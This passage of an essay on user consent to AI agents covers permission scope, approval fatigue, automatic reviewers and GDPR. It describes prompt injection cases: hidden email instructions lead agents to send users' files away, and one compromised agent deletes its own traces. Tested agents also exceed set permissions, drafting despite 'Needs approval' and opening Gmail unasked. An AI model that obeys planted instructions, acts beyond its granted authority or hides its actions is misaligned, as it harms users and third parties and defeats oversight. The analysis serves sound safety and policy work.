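| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Approvals varied sensibly, with the harmless phone call approved most often and the public post least, which suggests that people weren't simply approving things without thinking. Some participants may have understood well that the agent was about to read bank transactions and decided that this would help with the travel budget. As Yan points out, users may be happy to allow an action that exceeds the task. Also, none of the actions came from an attacker. The study shows that plain wording doesn't stop people from allowing extra access, but it doesn't show whether they understood the wording.

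A direct test of the second premise would ask new customers, just after they linked an inbox, whether a stranger's email could make the agent send their files away. These studies measured noticing, confidence, preferences and approvals, which are only related to that question. Together they make it likely that many users would answer wrongly, especially if the provider relied on a notice that most people overlook. They don't support the claim that users in general cannot understand the risk. The minimum is one sentence long, and nothing in the evidence suggests that people who read it would find it hard to understand.

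### Lessons from phones and browsers

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied a similar problem with the permission screens that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) draws on that work to examine the files that describe what an add-on lets an agent do, and adds that confusing terms and poor organisation can stop people from understanding a label even when they read it.

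In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that most users heeded browser warnings about malware and phishing. They examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary use. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. The design of the warnings made a large difference. When a site's security certificate failed a check, users went past a third of Firefox's warnings but 70% of Chrome's.

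The malware warnings concerned the page the user was about to open, filled the window, and offered a safe choice one click away. A consent screen for an agent has none of these advantages. Every customer sees it, before there is any particular danger, and the only completely safe choice is to give up the product. In this respect it resembles the old Android screen. An alert about a particular suspicious email would be closer to the browser warning, if it were rare and usually right.

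### Telling people to watch for an attack

When Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, it advised users on a help page to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that it isn't fair to ask this of regular users who don't program.

Much of the evidence supports him. To recognize a suspicious action, a user has to know what the agent normally does, and someone who has just installed it doesn't. She also has to be watching, which defeats the purpose of an agent that works while she does something else. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who didn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses of code, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. Given how IT professionals did in *Are You Sure?*, there is little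 reason to think that programmers would do better, so the objection could apply to them too.

Asking users to watch for trouble can be fair, as it is when a hospital sends patients home with a sheet that lists warning signs, such as fever or spreading redness, and gives a number to call. Anthropic's page for its browser agent also lists signs to look for. Users can follow such advice without technical knowledge, and it will help them catch some clumsy attacks. Anyone could also follow the other tips for Cowork, such as not giving it access to financial documents.

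The advice is fair as an extra precaution, because it doesn't burden the user. But if the provider treats it as one of the main safeguards, or blames a customer who failed to notice, it is asking her to do what trained people mostly couldn't do in an experiment. Her failure to notice doesn't make her consent uninformed, but she didn't promise to keep watch when she consented.

Willison has written about prompt injection for years, and he admits to running Anthropic's coding agent in a mode that skips its permission requests, although a malicious instruction "could cause havoc". His consent is about as informed as consent can be, so careless behaviour alone can't show that a user doesn't understand the risk.

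### The general case against consent by notice

Some scholars think better warnings can't fix consent, because the problem is the method of informing people through notices. Helen Nissenbaum described a "transparency paradox" in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). A privacy notice that fully describes a company's practices is too long and complicated for people to understand, while one short enough to understand leaves out details that matter.

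The paradox is a serious problem for privacy policies because the important facts are often in the details, such as which companies receive the data. It is less serious for prompt injection, because the fact users most need fits in one sentence and can stay in even a short notice. But the paradox also applies when a provider tries to convey the size of the risk, because an attack success rate means little without the test conditions.

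Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a diligent person deals with too many companies to manage her privacy with each of them, and that harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when she gave them away. The second point applies especially to agents. A user might link her inbox on Monday, add a folder of documents on Wednesday and let the agent send email on Friday. Each step looks reasonable, but with all three permissions together, a stranger could email instructions that lead the agent to send her documents away. If each screen describes only one permission, she can understand all three screens and still miss the risk of combining them.

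Agents also pass data on. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) describe a user who books a trip through her agent, which delegates the booking to a travel company's agent. That agent gives her name and travel dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. She has dealt only with her own agent and probably doesn't know the others are involved. Jenkins and colleagues warn that consent without a clear scope can spread through such chains indefinitely, to parties the user never meant to authorise.

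The most sweeping critics, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure routinely fails, in medicine and consumer credit as well as online. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to read, understand and use them. A failure at any point defeats the purpose, and people face too many disclosures to study them all, even if each were excellent. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it is cheap and few people oppose it.

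If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, a law requiring a prompt injection warning would mostly add another screen to click through. But their argument is weaker against telling a user one unfamiliar fact about what she is permitting than against disclosure meant to make consumers good judges of complicated products. And if disclosure usually fails to inform people, it is more natural to conclude that their clicks don't count as informed consent than that providers may stop telling them.

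### Timing, practice and advice

One way to answer the critics is to warn people later, when the danger is concrete. Android moved in this direction in 2015, when it began asking for many permissions when an app first needed them. An agent's permission screen could show a warning when the user is about to complete a risky combination: "With this permission, a message from a stranger could make the agent email your documents to someone else." That would answer Solove's objection for permissions within one product, but not for data already sent to a hotel's agent.

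Another reply is that people learn better from experience than from reading. In *Are You Sure?*, over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack while using the reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future. But these participants were the minority who had done well, and they were only stating an intention, so this doesn't show that experience changes behaviour. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which ten people carried out a guided security check and answered the same eight questions before and after. Their average score for protecting confidential information rose from 3.80 to 4.20, but their score for awareness of risk fell from 3.80 to 3.60, the only one of the eight to drop. The paper attributes the drop to a vague worry becoming practical knowledge. Completing the check may also have made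 participants feel safer than they were, and with ten people, a single changed answer could account for the drop.

A provider could demonstrate the risk during set-up. The agent would receive a practice email with a hidden instruction, and the user would watch it send a dummy file to an invented address. Half a minute of this would probably teach users the risk better than any written explanation. It would also exaggerate the odds, because the newest agents resist most attacks, so the provider would have to say that the demonstration was staged to succeed. Some customers would leave, but the court in *Montgomery* rejected the argument that fear of putting people off justifies withholding a risk from them.

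People can also rely on someone else's understanding. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people who face an unfamiliar choice usually want advice instead of data. Several developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed trusted agents more because their employer had set up safeguards around them. A consumer could similarly rely on a reviewer or a testing laboratory. If she knows roughly what she is permitting and a competent adviser has weighed the risk, her decision seems no worse than a patient's decision to follow a good doctor's recommendation. But advisers need facts too, and the developers of most agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had published no internal safety results. Detailed disclosure therefore remains useful even if no ordinary customer reads it.

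Software can also handle some decisions for users. Kochar and colleagues cite Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every site a user visits not to sell or share her data. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because it relied on companies to comply voluntarily, but California's attorney general and others have enforced Global Privacy Control. Such a signal can restrain an agent run by a hotel with a legal department, but it does nothing against an attacker, who will ignore the user's preferences.

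Their broader proposal would also help against attackers. They want the law to limit agents by default to the data a task needs, and to allow exceptions only with demonstrably informed consent. An agent answering the overnight email would start without access to the documents folder. If the message from the supposed accountant led it to request the bank statements, the user would face a question about three files and one unfamiliar address, which is much easier to understand than a general warning about prompt injection.

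## What a standing permission covers

A user who links her inbox to an agent consents once, and the agent may then act on that consent hundreds of times. She can't have pictured each act when she agreed. Whether she permitted a particular one depends on the scope of her consent, which *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines as the range of actions a person permits by consenting.

### How far a "yes" reaches

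Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses an imaginary summer house to explain the problem. The owner tells a friend that she may stay there, but it isn't obvious whether the friend may also bring her partner or her dog.

Dougherty holds that the public meaning of an owner's words outweighs her private intention. Suppose she tells a friend "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, and the friend has a Labrador. The friend may bring the Labrador, even if the owner privately objects to Labradors. Dougherty rejects two other views of what a permission covers. On the first, it covers what the owner had in mind, because consent matters as a way for people to control their own boundaries. The second adds that she must have communicated the permission, since one that nobody has heard can't guide anyone.

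Dougherty's alternative, the Due Diligence Principle, has three conditions, which Ichikawa (2022) quotes in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. First, the person must have given consent and not revoked it. Second, the reliable evidence available at the time of the act must sufficiently support the interpretation that she meant her consent to cover the act. Third, the evidence the other party would have after making the inquiries they ought to make must also sufficiently support that interpretation. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

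The duty to inquire falls on the AI agent's provider, since software can't owe duties. The provider also wrote the consent screen, which is a large part of the evidence of what the user meant to allow. Clicking "Allow access to Gmail" is good evidence that she meant the agent to look up a hotel booking, but poor evidence that she meant it to write to her landlord. Asking her would take a few seconds, so it's hard to excuse guessing about anything serious.

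Woodard complains that the principle is hard to use because people must weigh conventions, context, personal history and stakes, and two people in a dispute will weigh them differently. This is a fair complaint, especially about a product whose designers must set the rules for millions of strangers in advance. But the designers still have to choose when the agent will stop and ask, and the principle at least implies that it should ask more readily where mistakes are more serious.

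Agency law has a similar test for human agents. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wishes him to act. His authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, gives the example of a driver who takes a package across the country for someone and may buy petrol on that person's behalf. It also describes a case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement among a hospital's admission papers, and the court held that he had no authority to sign it. An AI agent that accepts a shop's terms at the checkout could easily exceed its authority in the same way.

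Apparent authority protects third parties by binding a principal when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A principal can therefore owe a shop for a purchase she never authorised. These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because a program can't legally be an agent, but they help to separate a user's dispute with her provider from her dispute with the shop.

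### Three acts the user didn't want

Linking an account determines what an agent can technically do. The user has usually permitted less than that, and may have wanted less still. Software makers blur the difference by calling abilities "permissions". *The authority problem*, by lawyers at FBT Gibbons, warns that an authenticated transaction, meaning one with a valid login, is not necessarily authorised.

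*AI Agents and the Law* mentions a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. If the user had set a $10 limit, the purchase would plainly have exceeded her permission, even though her saved card made it possible. Without a limit, a request for eggs still implies a sensible price, which is hard to pin down just after a bird flu outbreak. A human agent who spends $150 on a courier when told to spend at most $100 may have to pay the extra $50 himself, but an AI agent has no money to do so.

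The shop saw a valid login and a working card, so it had every reason to think the order was genuine. The model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, leads to the same result without any inquiry into authority. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, and she can't deny that attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. As far as the shop is concerned, she may therefore have bought the eggs, even though she never permitted the provider's agent to buy them at that price. Payment law has its own rules about who bears the loss. FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* advises businesses to separate the authority to search from the authority to buy, pay, substitute and renew. With separate permissions, a user who had allowed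 searching but not buying would have received a list of prices.

Suppose next that a user tells her agent to send her bank statements to Anna, meaning her accountant. Her address book also contains a former colleague named Anna, and the agent sends the statements to the colleague. On Dougherty's principle, the agent went outside her permission rather than carrying it out badly, because the evidence didn't settle which Anna she meant and asking her would have. If she had never saved the accountant's address, and everything else pointed to the colleague, the message might fall within her consent even though she didn't want it sent, as in the Labrador case.

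Suppose instead the agent guesses and picks the accountant. By Dougherty's principle, her consent didn't cover this message either, because the agent didn't have enough evidence, even though she got what she asked for. Ichikawa objects to results like this. In his example, a guest asks to use an owner's back yard while the owner is away. The owner says yes, but a passing train drowns out his answer. If the guest goes ahead without checking, he is careless about the owner's rights but doesn't violate them, because the owner did consent. This seems to describe a lucky guess better than Dougherty's principle does. The user can still complain that the provider built an agent that guesses.

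Agents often guess whether they have permission. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Wajo tested several agents in a simulated world of businesses and correspondents. In one kind of trap, the user leaned towards sending a message without authorising it, for example by saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved. With only basic instructions, three current models avoided unauthorised contact in 45% to 68% of runs. Wajo's own assistant, Fo, avoided it in 93% of runs, and in 91% with its guardrails switched off, so most of its lead came from the rest of the software that Wajo had built around the model. The size of that lead is somewhat suspect because Wajo designed both the test and Fo. The other models' failures are more informative, because each trap had a matching control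 in which sending the message was right, and those models sent it nearly every time.

Hidden instructions are the hardest case because the agent stays within the access it has. The woman with the overnight email had linked both her inbox and her documents folder. Her provider could argue that the agent did only what she had allowed it to do, which was to read files and send email.

US computer crime law can support that kind of reasoning. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to run a licence plate search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department's policy restricted the purposes for which he could search it. But *Van Buren* concerns criminal liability for computer use. For delegated power, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points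 to an older principle of agency law, that authority is limited to the purpose for which the principal gave it.

By that standard she did not permit the email. It served no purpose of hers, and nothing she said or did suggested that she wanted it. The stranger who planted the message claimed in it that the account holder had already approved the check, but a stranger can't create authority by asserting that it exists. If her provider had explained the danger, she may have accepted the risk of such an attack, but she still did not permit the attack itself.

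An innocent outsider might have a better argument than the provider for relying on the user's permission. OpenAI's test attack made an agent send a resignation letter to its user's chief executive. In a real case, the chief executive would have seen the letter arrive from the user's own account and could have argued that she had given the agent free use of it. She would reply that linking her inbox to an agent doesn't show her employer that the agent may resign for her. A court would probably ask whether the chief executive had checked with her before hiring a replacement.

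### Many prompts or a hidden reviewer

Few people would want an agent that asks before every step, even though providers could avoid most of these disputes that way. Olieslagers and colleagues found that Fo's caution required more replies from the user. On the tasks that contained traps, she had to answer Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the models with basic instructions. On the controls, where the answer was always yes, she had to answer Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with at most 0.19 for those models.

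People differ in what they want to allow, so a fixed rule would not suit all customers, though it would spare them the questions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share her passport details.

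One review covers 21 proposed systems that let each user have her own rules. Their designers pursue three main aims: little work for the user, rules precise enough for formal analysis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. No system fully achieves all three. Twelve reduce the user's work, and five of those ask her for no rules, instead predicting suitable ones from her request and its context. A predicted rule may limit the damage from an attack, but it's a guess about her consent, and she may never learn what the rule is.

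In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents, using test accounts.

| Agent | Who approved actions | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | The user, or sometimes an automatic reviewer | With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Old sessions kept their access to a folder, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
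| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, every time | No way to approve anything in advance |
| Codex | The user, or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody | No permission controls for its remote browser |

These products tend towards two extremes. Either the user answers a stream of prompts, or a model reviews the actions by standards she can neither inspect nor adjust. In ChatGPT's agent mode, she had neither kind of control, and ChatGPT opened Gmail through the remote browser without her permission, which it needed for the same access in chat mode. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before some consequential steps, but Michael and Roesner found no setting that let a user require this or forbid any action.

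The draft Claude created did no harm, since nobody received it. It is still troubling, because "Needs approval" states the limits of a user's consent about as clearly as a user can, and the app went beyond them. The only stricter setting was to block the tool completely. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

### How people answer the prompts

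Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests for approval multiply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people clicking "approve" gradually "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were approving 93% of requests at about that time. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

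A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve commands without reading them, because most commands are routine and a careful reader would approve them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. Perhaps they see a plan as a question about what they want, and a request to run one command as a formality.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make that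 reviewer the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

Ordinary people did much better in Yan's study, where those who decided on each action separately refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. They judged a short series of plain descriptions, whereas Anthropic's testers read computer commands. The people and tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that asking less often, in plainer words, would help.

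Many users turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with approvals switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These figures all come from users of a coding tool, and nobody has published equivalent ones for people who let an agent answer their email.

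Anthropic's solution is auto mode, the automatic reviewer in its experiment. It became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection.

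Even a very good reviewer can't fully replace the user's decision. It can compare an action with her request and recognise a destructive command, but it can't account for wishes she hasn't stated, such as not wanting her sister to hear about the house sale yet. Auto mode may well make a broad permission safer, but it doesn't establish what the user meant to permit.

Approval fatigue also weakens a legal argument that providers may want to use. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that an agent might gain implied authority when a user has repeatedly let it do a type of task without intervening. This is sensible for a human assistant whose employer sees the results each day. But if a user has stopped reading an agent's requests, her failure to object is poor evidence that she agrees.

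### Asking about fewer things

Ashley Zlatinov, head of product public policy at Anthropic, told a webinar that an agent asking for approval every 15 or 20 seconds would produce "consent fatigue", as cookie banners have. The obvious remedy is to require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Zlatinov wondered which high-risk areas should always require consent and which ones users could adjust.

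Sending, paying, deleting and publishing belong on the list of actions that need approval. Reading can also disclose private information, because a web address can carry data. An agent that opens a link ending in the user's account number has sent the number to whoever runs the site. A better rule would require approval whenever private information is about to go somewhere new. If the ten routine replies in the overnight email all went to people the user had already written to, this rule would have left her with one question that morning instead of eleven.

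A compromised agent may misdescribe the step it asks her to approve, so the request itself can be unreliable.

For bank transfers and password changes, the agent could let the user complete the last step herself. She would see the payee and the amount on the bank's own page and have to do more than tap a button. An invoice with a fraudulent account number could still fool her, as it could without an agent. Most people rarely make transfers or change passwords, so this would seldom interrupt them. The provider would also need to keep the agent away from password reset emails, or an attacker could use the agent to change her passwords without her.

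### Ending a permission and asking again

A permission can also expire, either when a task ends or after a fixed time. At present a dot's login lasts as long as the website's session, which the site probably set with human visitors in mind. Expiry closes access that the user has forgotten about, though it does nothing about a malicious email that arrives tomorrow. If permissions expired every week, users would have one more prompt to click through. Providers could start by expiring permissions that an agent hasn't used for a month.

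The user should also be able to end a permission at any time. Agency law lets a principal revoke actual authority even after agreeing not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of the six allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork was an exception. To permanently withdraw its access to a folder, a user had to use her operating system's controls, if suitable ones existed, or uninstall the app.

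Revoking permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and outsiders may not know that the permission has ended. Under the Restatement, apparent authority continues until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A hotel that has taken bookings from someone's agent all year might hold her to a booking the agent makes after she revokes permission, so she may need to tell the hotel as well as the provider.

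An activity log shows her what the agent did while she wasn't watching. She can't get the bank statements back, but she can warn her bank and unlink the folder. The log must be stored where the agent can't alter it, since the compromised email agent in *Are You Sure?* deleted both the request and its reply. Jenkins and colleagues warn that such records can become a form of surveillance. A full log of an agent that handles someone's inbox is nearly a second copy of it. For most purposes, the provider could record the action, the recipient and the file names without the contents, and delete the entries after a few months.

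All these remedies help a user whose wishes change, but sometimes the facts change and only the provider knows. Someone who was already sharing private files with Claude's chat service in October 2025 had agreed to do so before Rehberger reported that an attacker could steal them. Under the Restatement, a human agent's actual authority ends when circumstances arise that should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Dougherty's principle can lead to the same result because it depends on the evidence at the time of each act, so an earlier consent may no longer cover everything it once did.

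A provider should therefore ask again when it learns something that would have been material to the user's original decision, such as a specific flaw that will stay unfixed or a new ability, like signing in to websites, that makes the existing access more dangerous. Jenkins and colleagues ask who should have the authority to suspend approval when a company updates an agent or connects it to new tools. The provider is the natural choice because it learns of these changes first. It could pause the affected access until the user answers, which would also protect customers who never open the message. An update that only makes the agent safer needs no new consent, and asking for it would use up user attention that the provider may need later.

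The October change to Claude's apps is a harder case. A user may have linked her inbox because the app asked before each action, and in new sessions an automatic reviewer now makes most of those decisions by default. If Anthropic's tests are a good guide, she is now safer from attackers. But she has lost the chance to refuse an email for her own reasons, and she may have linked the inbox only because she had that chance. Anthropic could ask her once, when she next opens the app, whether she still wants to approve each email before it goes out.

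## Free choice, and the people who were never asked

Asking a user to consent again is only useful if she is free to refuse. Informed consent requires this freedom, called voluntariness, and it can be missing even when the provider has told her everything. Even if she chooses freely, her choice can expose people who never agreed to anything, because other people wrote most of what is in her inbox.

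### Pressure, trickery and having few options

Jenkins and colleagues define coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, and manipulation as covertly undermining her decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness without her knowledge. Persuasion is neither, because it appeals openly to her judgement. Their example is an agent that nudges its user to stand up. The nudge serves her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer that monitors her behaviour.

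An agent can also manipulate users when it asks for more access. The request "Link your bank account so I can check this invoice" is persuasion if the agent needs the account to check the invoice, but manipulation if it doesn't and its maker wants the data for something else.

Having few good options is different from being coerced. A patient who will die without surgery can still consent to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness and is adding an option. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by what happens to the person who refuses. Refusing a threat would leave her worse off than she could normally, or rightfully, have expected to be, while refusing an offer leaves her where she was.

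### Four cases

Suppose an email service switches on an agent overnight for all its customers. If they can switch it off, nobody has coerced them, but they haven't done anything to show consent either. Silence sometimes counts as consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who moves a board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Members who say nothing have agreed, because they know he is asking, have time to object, can do so easily and won't suffer much for it. A default could meet these conditions if the service announced it prominently, waited a week and offered a "No" button. But if a customer first discovers the setting in March, her silence since January isn't consent. A default also matters less when the agent starts with no access and the user has to link each account herself.

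Bundling an agent with a service people need can be harder to excuse. A start-up that sells a new email service with a built-in agent is making an offer, which a person can decline by keeping her old account. But if the company that has run her email for fifteen years tells her to accept the agent or lose her address, that is much closer to a threat, because her bank, her doctor and her children's school all use that address. The company may be entitled to close a free account, but it can't present her click as evidence that she freely accepted the agent's risks. It could avoid the problem by letting her remove the agent.

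Employers can normally choose the tools their staff use. An office worker who has to run an agent on company files is following an instruction, so it would be odd to treat her click as her own acceptance of the risk. OpenAI lets organisations control which features their staff can use, so the administrator who decides may not be the person whose messages the agent reads. The worker's inbox probably contains some personal messages, such as a note to the personnel department about an illness. If she could lose her job for refusing access to them, her agreement is hardly free. European data protection regulators have long doubted employees' consent for this reason, so the employer usually needs another justification for the access.

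The last case is a man who can't use his hands. An agent is the only practical way for him to do his own banking. Without it, he has to ask his brother, who then sees all his finances. His options are limited, but the provider didn't limit them, and he can consent as validly as the patient who needs surgery. Refusing him the agent for his own protection would take away his independence and his privacy from his family.

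The provider still has power over him because he can't easily leave if the safeguards are poor or the price goes up. Standard safety advice also serves him badly. Anthropic warns against using its browser agent for financial accounts, but that advice only suits people who can manage those accounts some other way. Jenkins and colleagues add that people can become dependent on an agent too gradually to notice. He might choose the agent freely at first and, within a year, have given up the other help that made refusing possible.

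### Whether adults may take the risk

OpenAI says it explains the risks of certain features "so users can make informed decisions". John Stuart Mill defended the idea behind this in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may interfere with an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. He imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might not collapse, others should warn him and let him decide.

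The argument for letting users decide is that nobody else knows what an agent is worth to them. A woman whose inbox is mostly newsletters and school notices might save an hour a day and risk very little. A rule strict enough to protect a journalist's sources would take the agent away from her, and from a man who can't use his hands. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection, though it expected them to try hard. A ban at that point would have denied people help to prevent a harm of unknown size.

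People can favour limits on the risks users may accept without thinking users are fools. They can start from Mill, who allowed stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if he doesn't know the danger and there is no time to warn him. Many users probably don't know that their AI agents have unfixed vulnerabilities, and the rest can't tell from the published figures how large the risk is. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term soft paternalism for stepping in when a person's choice isn't substantially voluntary, which includes choices made in ignorance. Stopping someone on these grounds doesn't override her considered judgement, since she hasn't formed one.

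Limits on providers can also have a non-paternalistic reason. No single customer can negotiate with OpenAI or Meta for a safer agent, so she can only take the one on sale or go without. A minimum standard for every provider might give her the safer agent she would have chosen if anyone had offered it.

Kochar and colleagues propose a restricted default that an informed adult could loosen. This would give both sides much of what they want, but they would still disagree about people who loosen every restriction without reading the warning. For these people, the autonomy argument seems stronger, provided that they had a fair chance to learn about the risk and are endangering only what is theirs.

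Data protection authorities have so far issued both warnings and firmer advice. In February 2026 the Dutch authority called the open-source agent OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). Mill would have approved of this approach, because the authority warned people and left the choice to them.

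Spain's authority, the AEPD, was firmer that month about an agent very like the one in the overnight email example. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes an agent that answers email automatically, takes in messages with no guarantee that they are safe, and has unrestricted access to sensitive information, and concludes that this configuration "should not be allowed". The guidance applies a "Rule of 2", under which an agent may combine at most two of untrusted input, sensitive access and unsupervised action. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but is broader, because unsupervised action includes changing the agent's own memory as well as sending something out.

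The AEPD wrote this for organisations and did not cover private use at home, so it isn't overruling anyone's decision about their own mail. An organisation that runs such an agent is mostly risking other people's information, and a private user is too, to a lesser extent.

### Other people's letters

The woman with the overnight email might have a letter in her inbox from her sister about a biopsy, and a folder that a colleague shares with her might contain his salary. Privacy International recommends that people ask, for each use of an agent, what happens to their family's and employer's data as well as their own. By linking her inbox, the woman can give up some of her own right to complain about what happens to her information, but she can't give up her sister's, just as she couldn't consent to surgery on her sister.

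This doesn't mean she needs her sister's permission before any software processes the letter. Email services have scanned messages for spam for decades without asking the senders. A recipient may file a letter or have someone read it aloud to her, and using an agent to sort or summarise it seems similar. The shared folder is different because the colleague gave her access so that she could do her job. That access doesn't entitle her to connect his files to an agent of her choosing.

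A defender of agents could go further and argue that everyone who sends an email accepts that the recipient may be careless. People lose phones, reuse passwords and forward messages to the wrong person. On this view, a hijacked agent is one more way for an email to reach the wrong people, and those who want secrecy shouldn't put things in writing.

This is partly right, because the sister accepted some risk by writing. But accepting a risk doesn't excuse carelessness, any more than a patient's consent excuses a surgeon who didn't wash. The argument also works only if the sister knows what she is accepting. She can judge how careless the recipient is and decide to ring her instead, but she can't allow for an agent she doesn't know about. The harm from an agent is also likely to be worse, because a careless person usually leaks one message, while an attacker who controls an agent could have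 it search ten years of mail for the word "diagnosis".

Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders, and suggest that agents acting for several people will need group consent. Group consent might be practical for a family calendar, but not for an inbox with letters from two thousand people, some of whom have died.

Most of the exposure therefore needs some justification other than consent, as driving does. Pedestrians never agree to the danger from cars, but motorists may impose it because almost everyone benefits from driving, the law requires working brakes, and insurers pay when someone gets hurt. An agent with good safeguards and limited access could perhaps meet a similar standard. Meeting it would include designing tasks to need less data. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, where an agent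 could ask the organiser about that one name instead of downloading the whole list.

### Consent and its alternatives under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal information, and the UK has a closely related version. US privacy law relies mostly on notice and choice, as Kochar and colleagues explain, whereas the GDPR prohibits any use of personal data without one of six legal bases, one of which is consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

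Regulators judging whether consent is free must pay close attention to whether a service requires consent to data use that it doesn't need. For example, an email agent needs to read a user's messages, but its maker doesn't need to train new models on them. The law also requires explicit consent when a company relies on consent to use health or other especially sensitive data. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, the UK Information Commissioner's Office doubts that agents will often meet this standard unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the agent also works properly without such data. It adds that complex data flows make it harder to remove someone's information after they withdraw consent.

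A provider may not need consent, however. It can use the data that is necessary to perform its contract with the user, which probably covers reading the mail she asked it to answer. It can also rely on legitimate interests if it passes a balancing test. According to the AEPD, the purpose must be clear, the data use must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

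For the sister's letter, the most likely legal basis is legitimate interests, because she has no contract with the provider and doesn't know it is involved. The provider must then weigh her rights against those interests, whatever the user clicked. Because the letter concerns her health, the provider must also meet one of the law's extra conditions for sensitive data. It doesn't have her explicit consent, and it is hard to see which other condition would apply.

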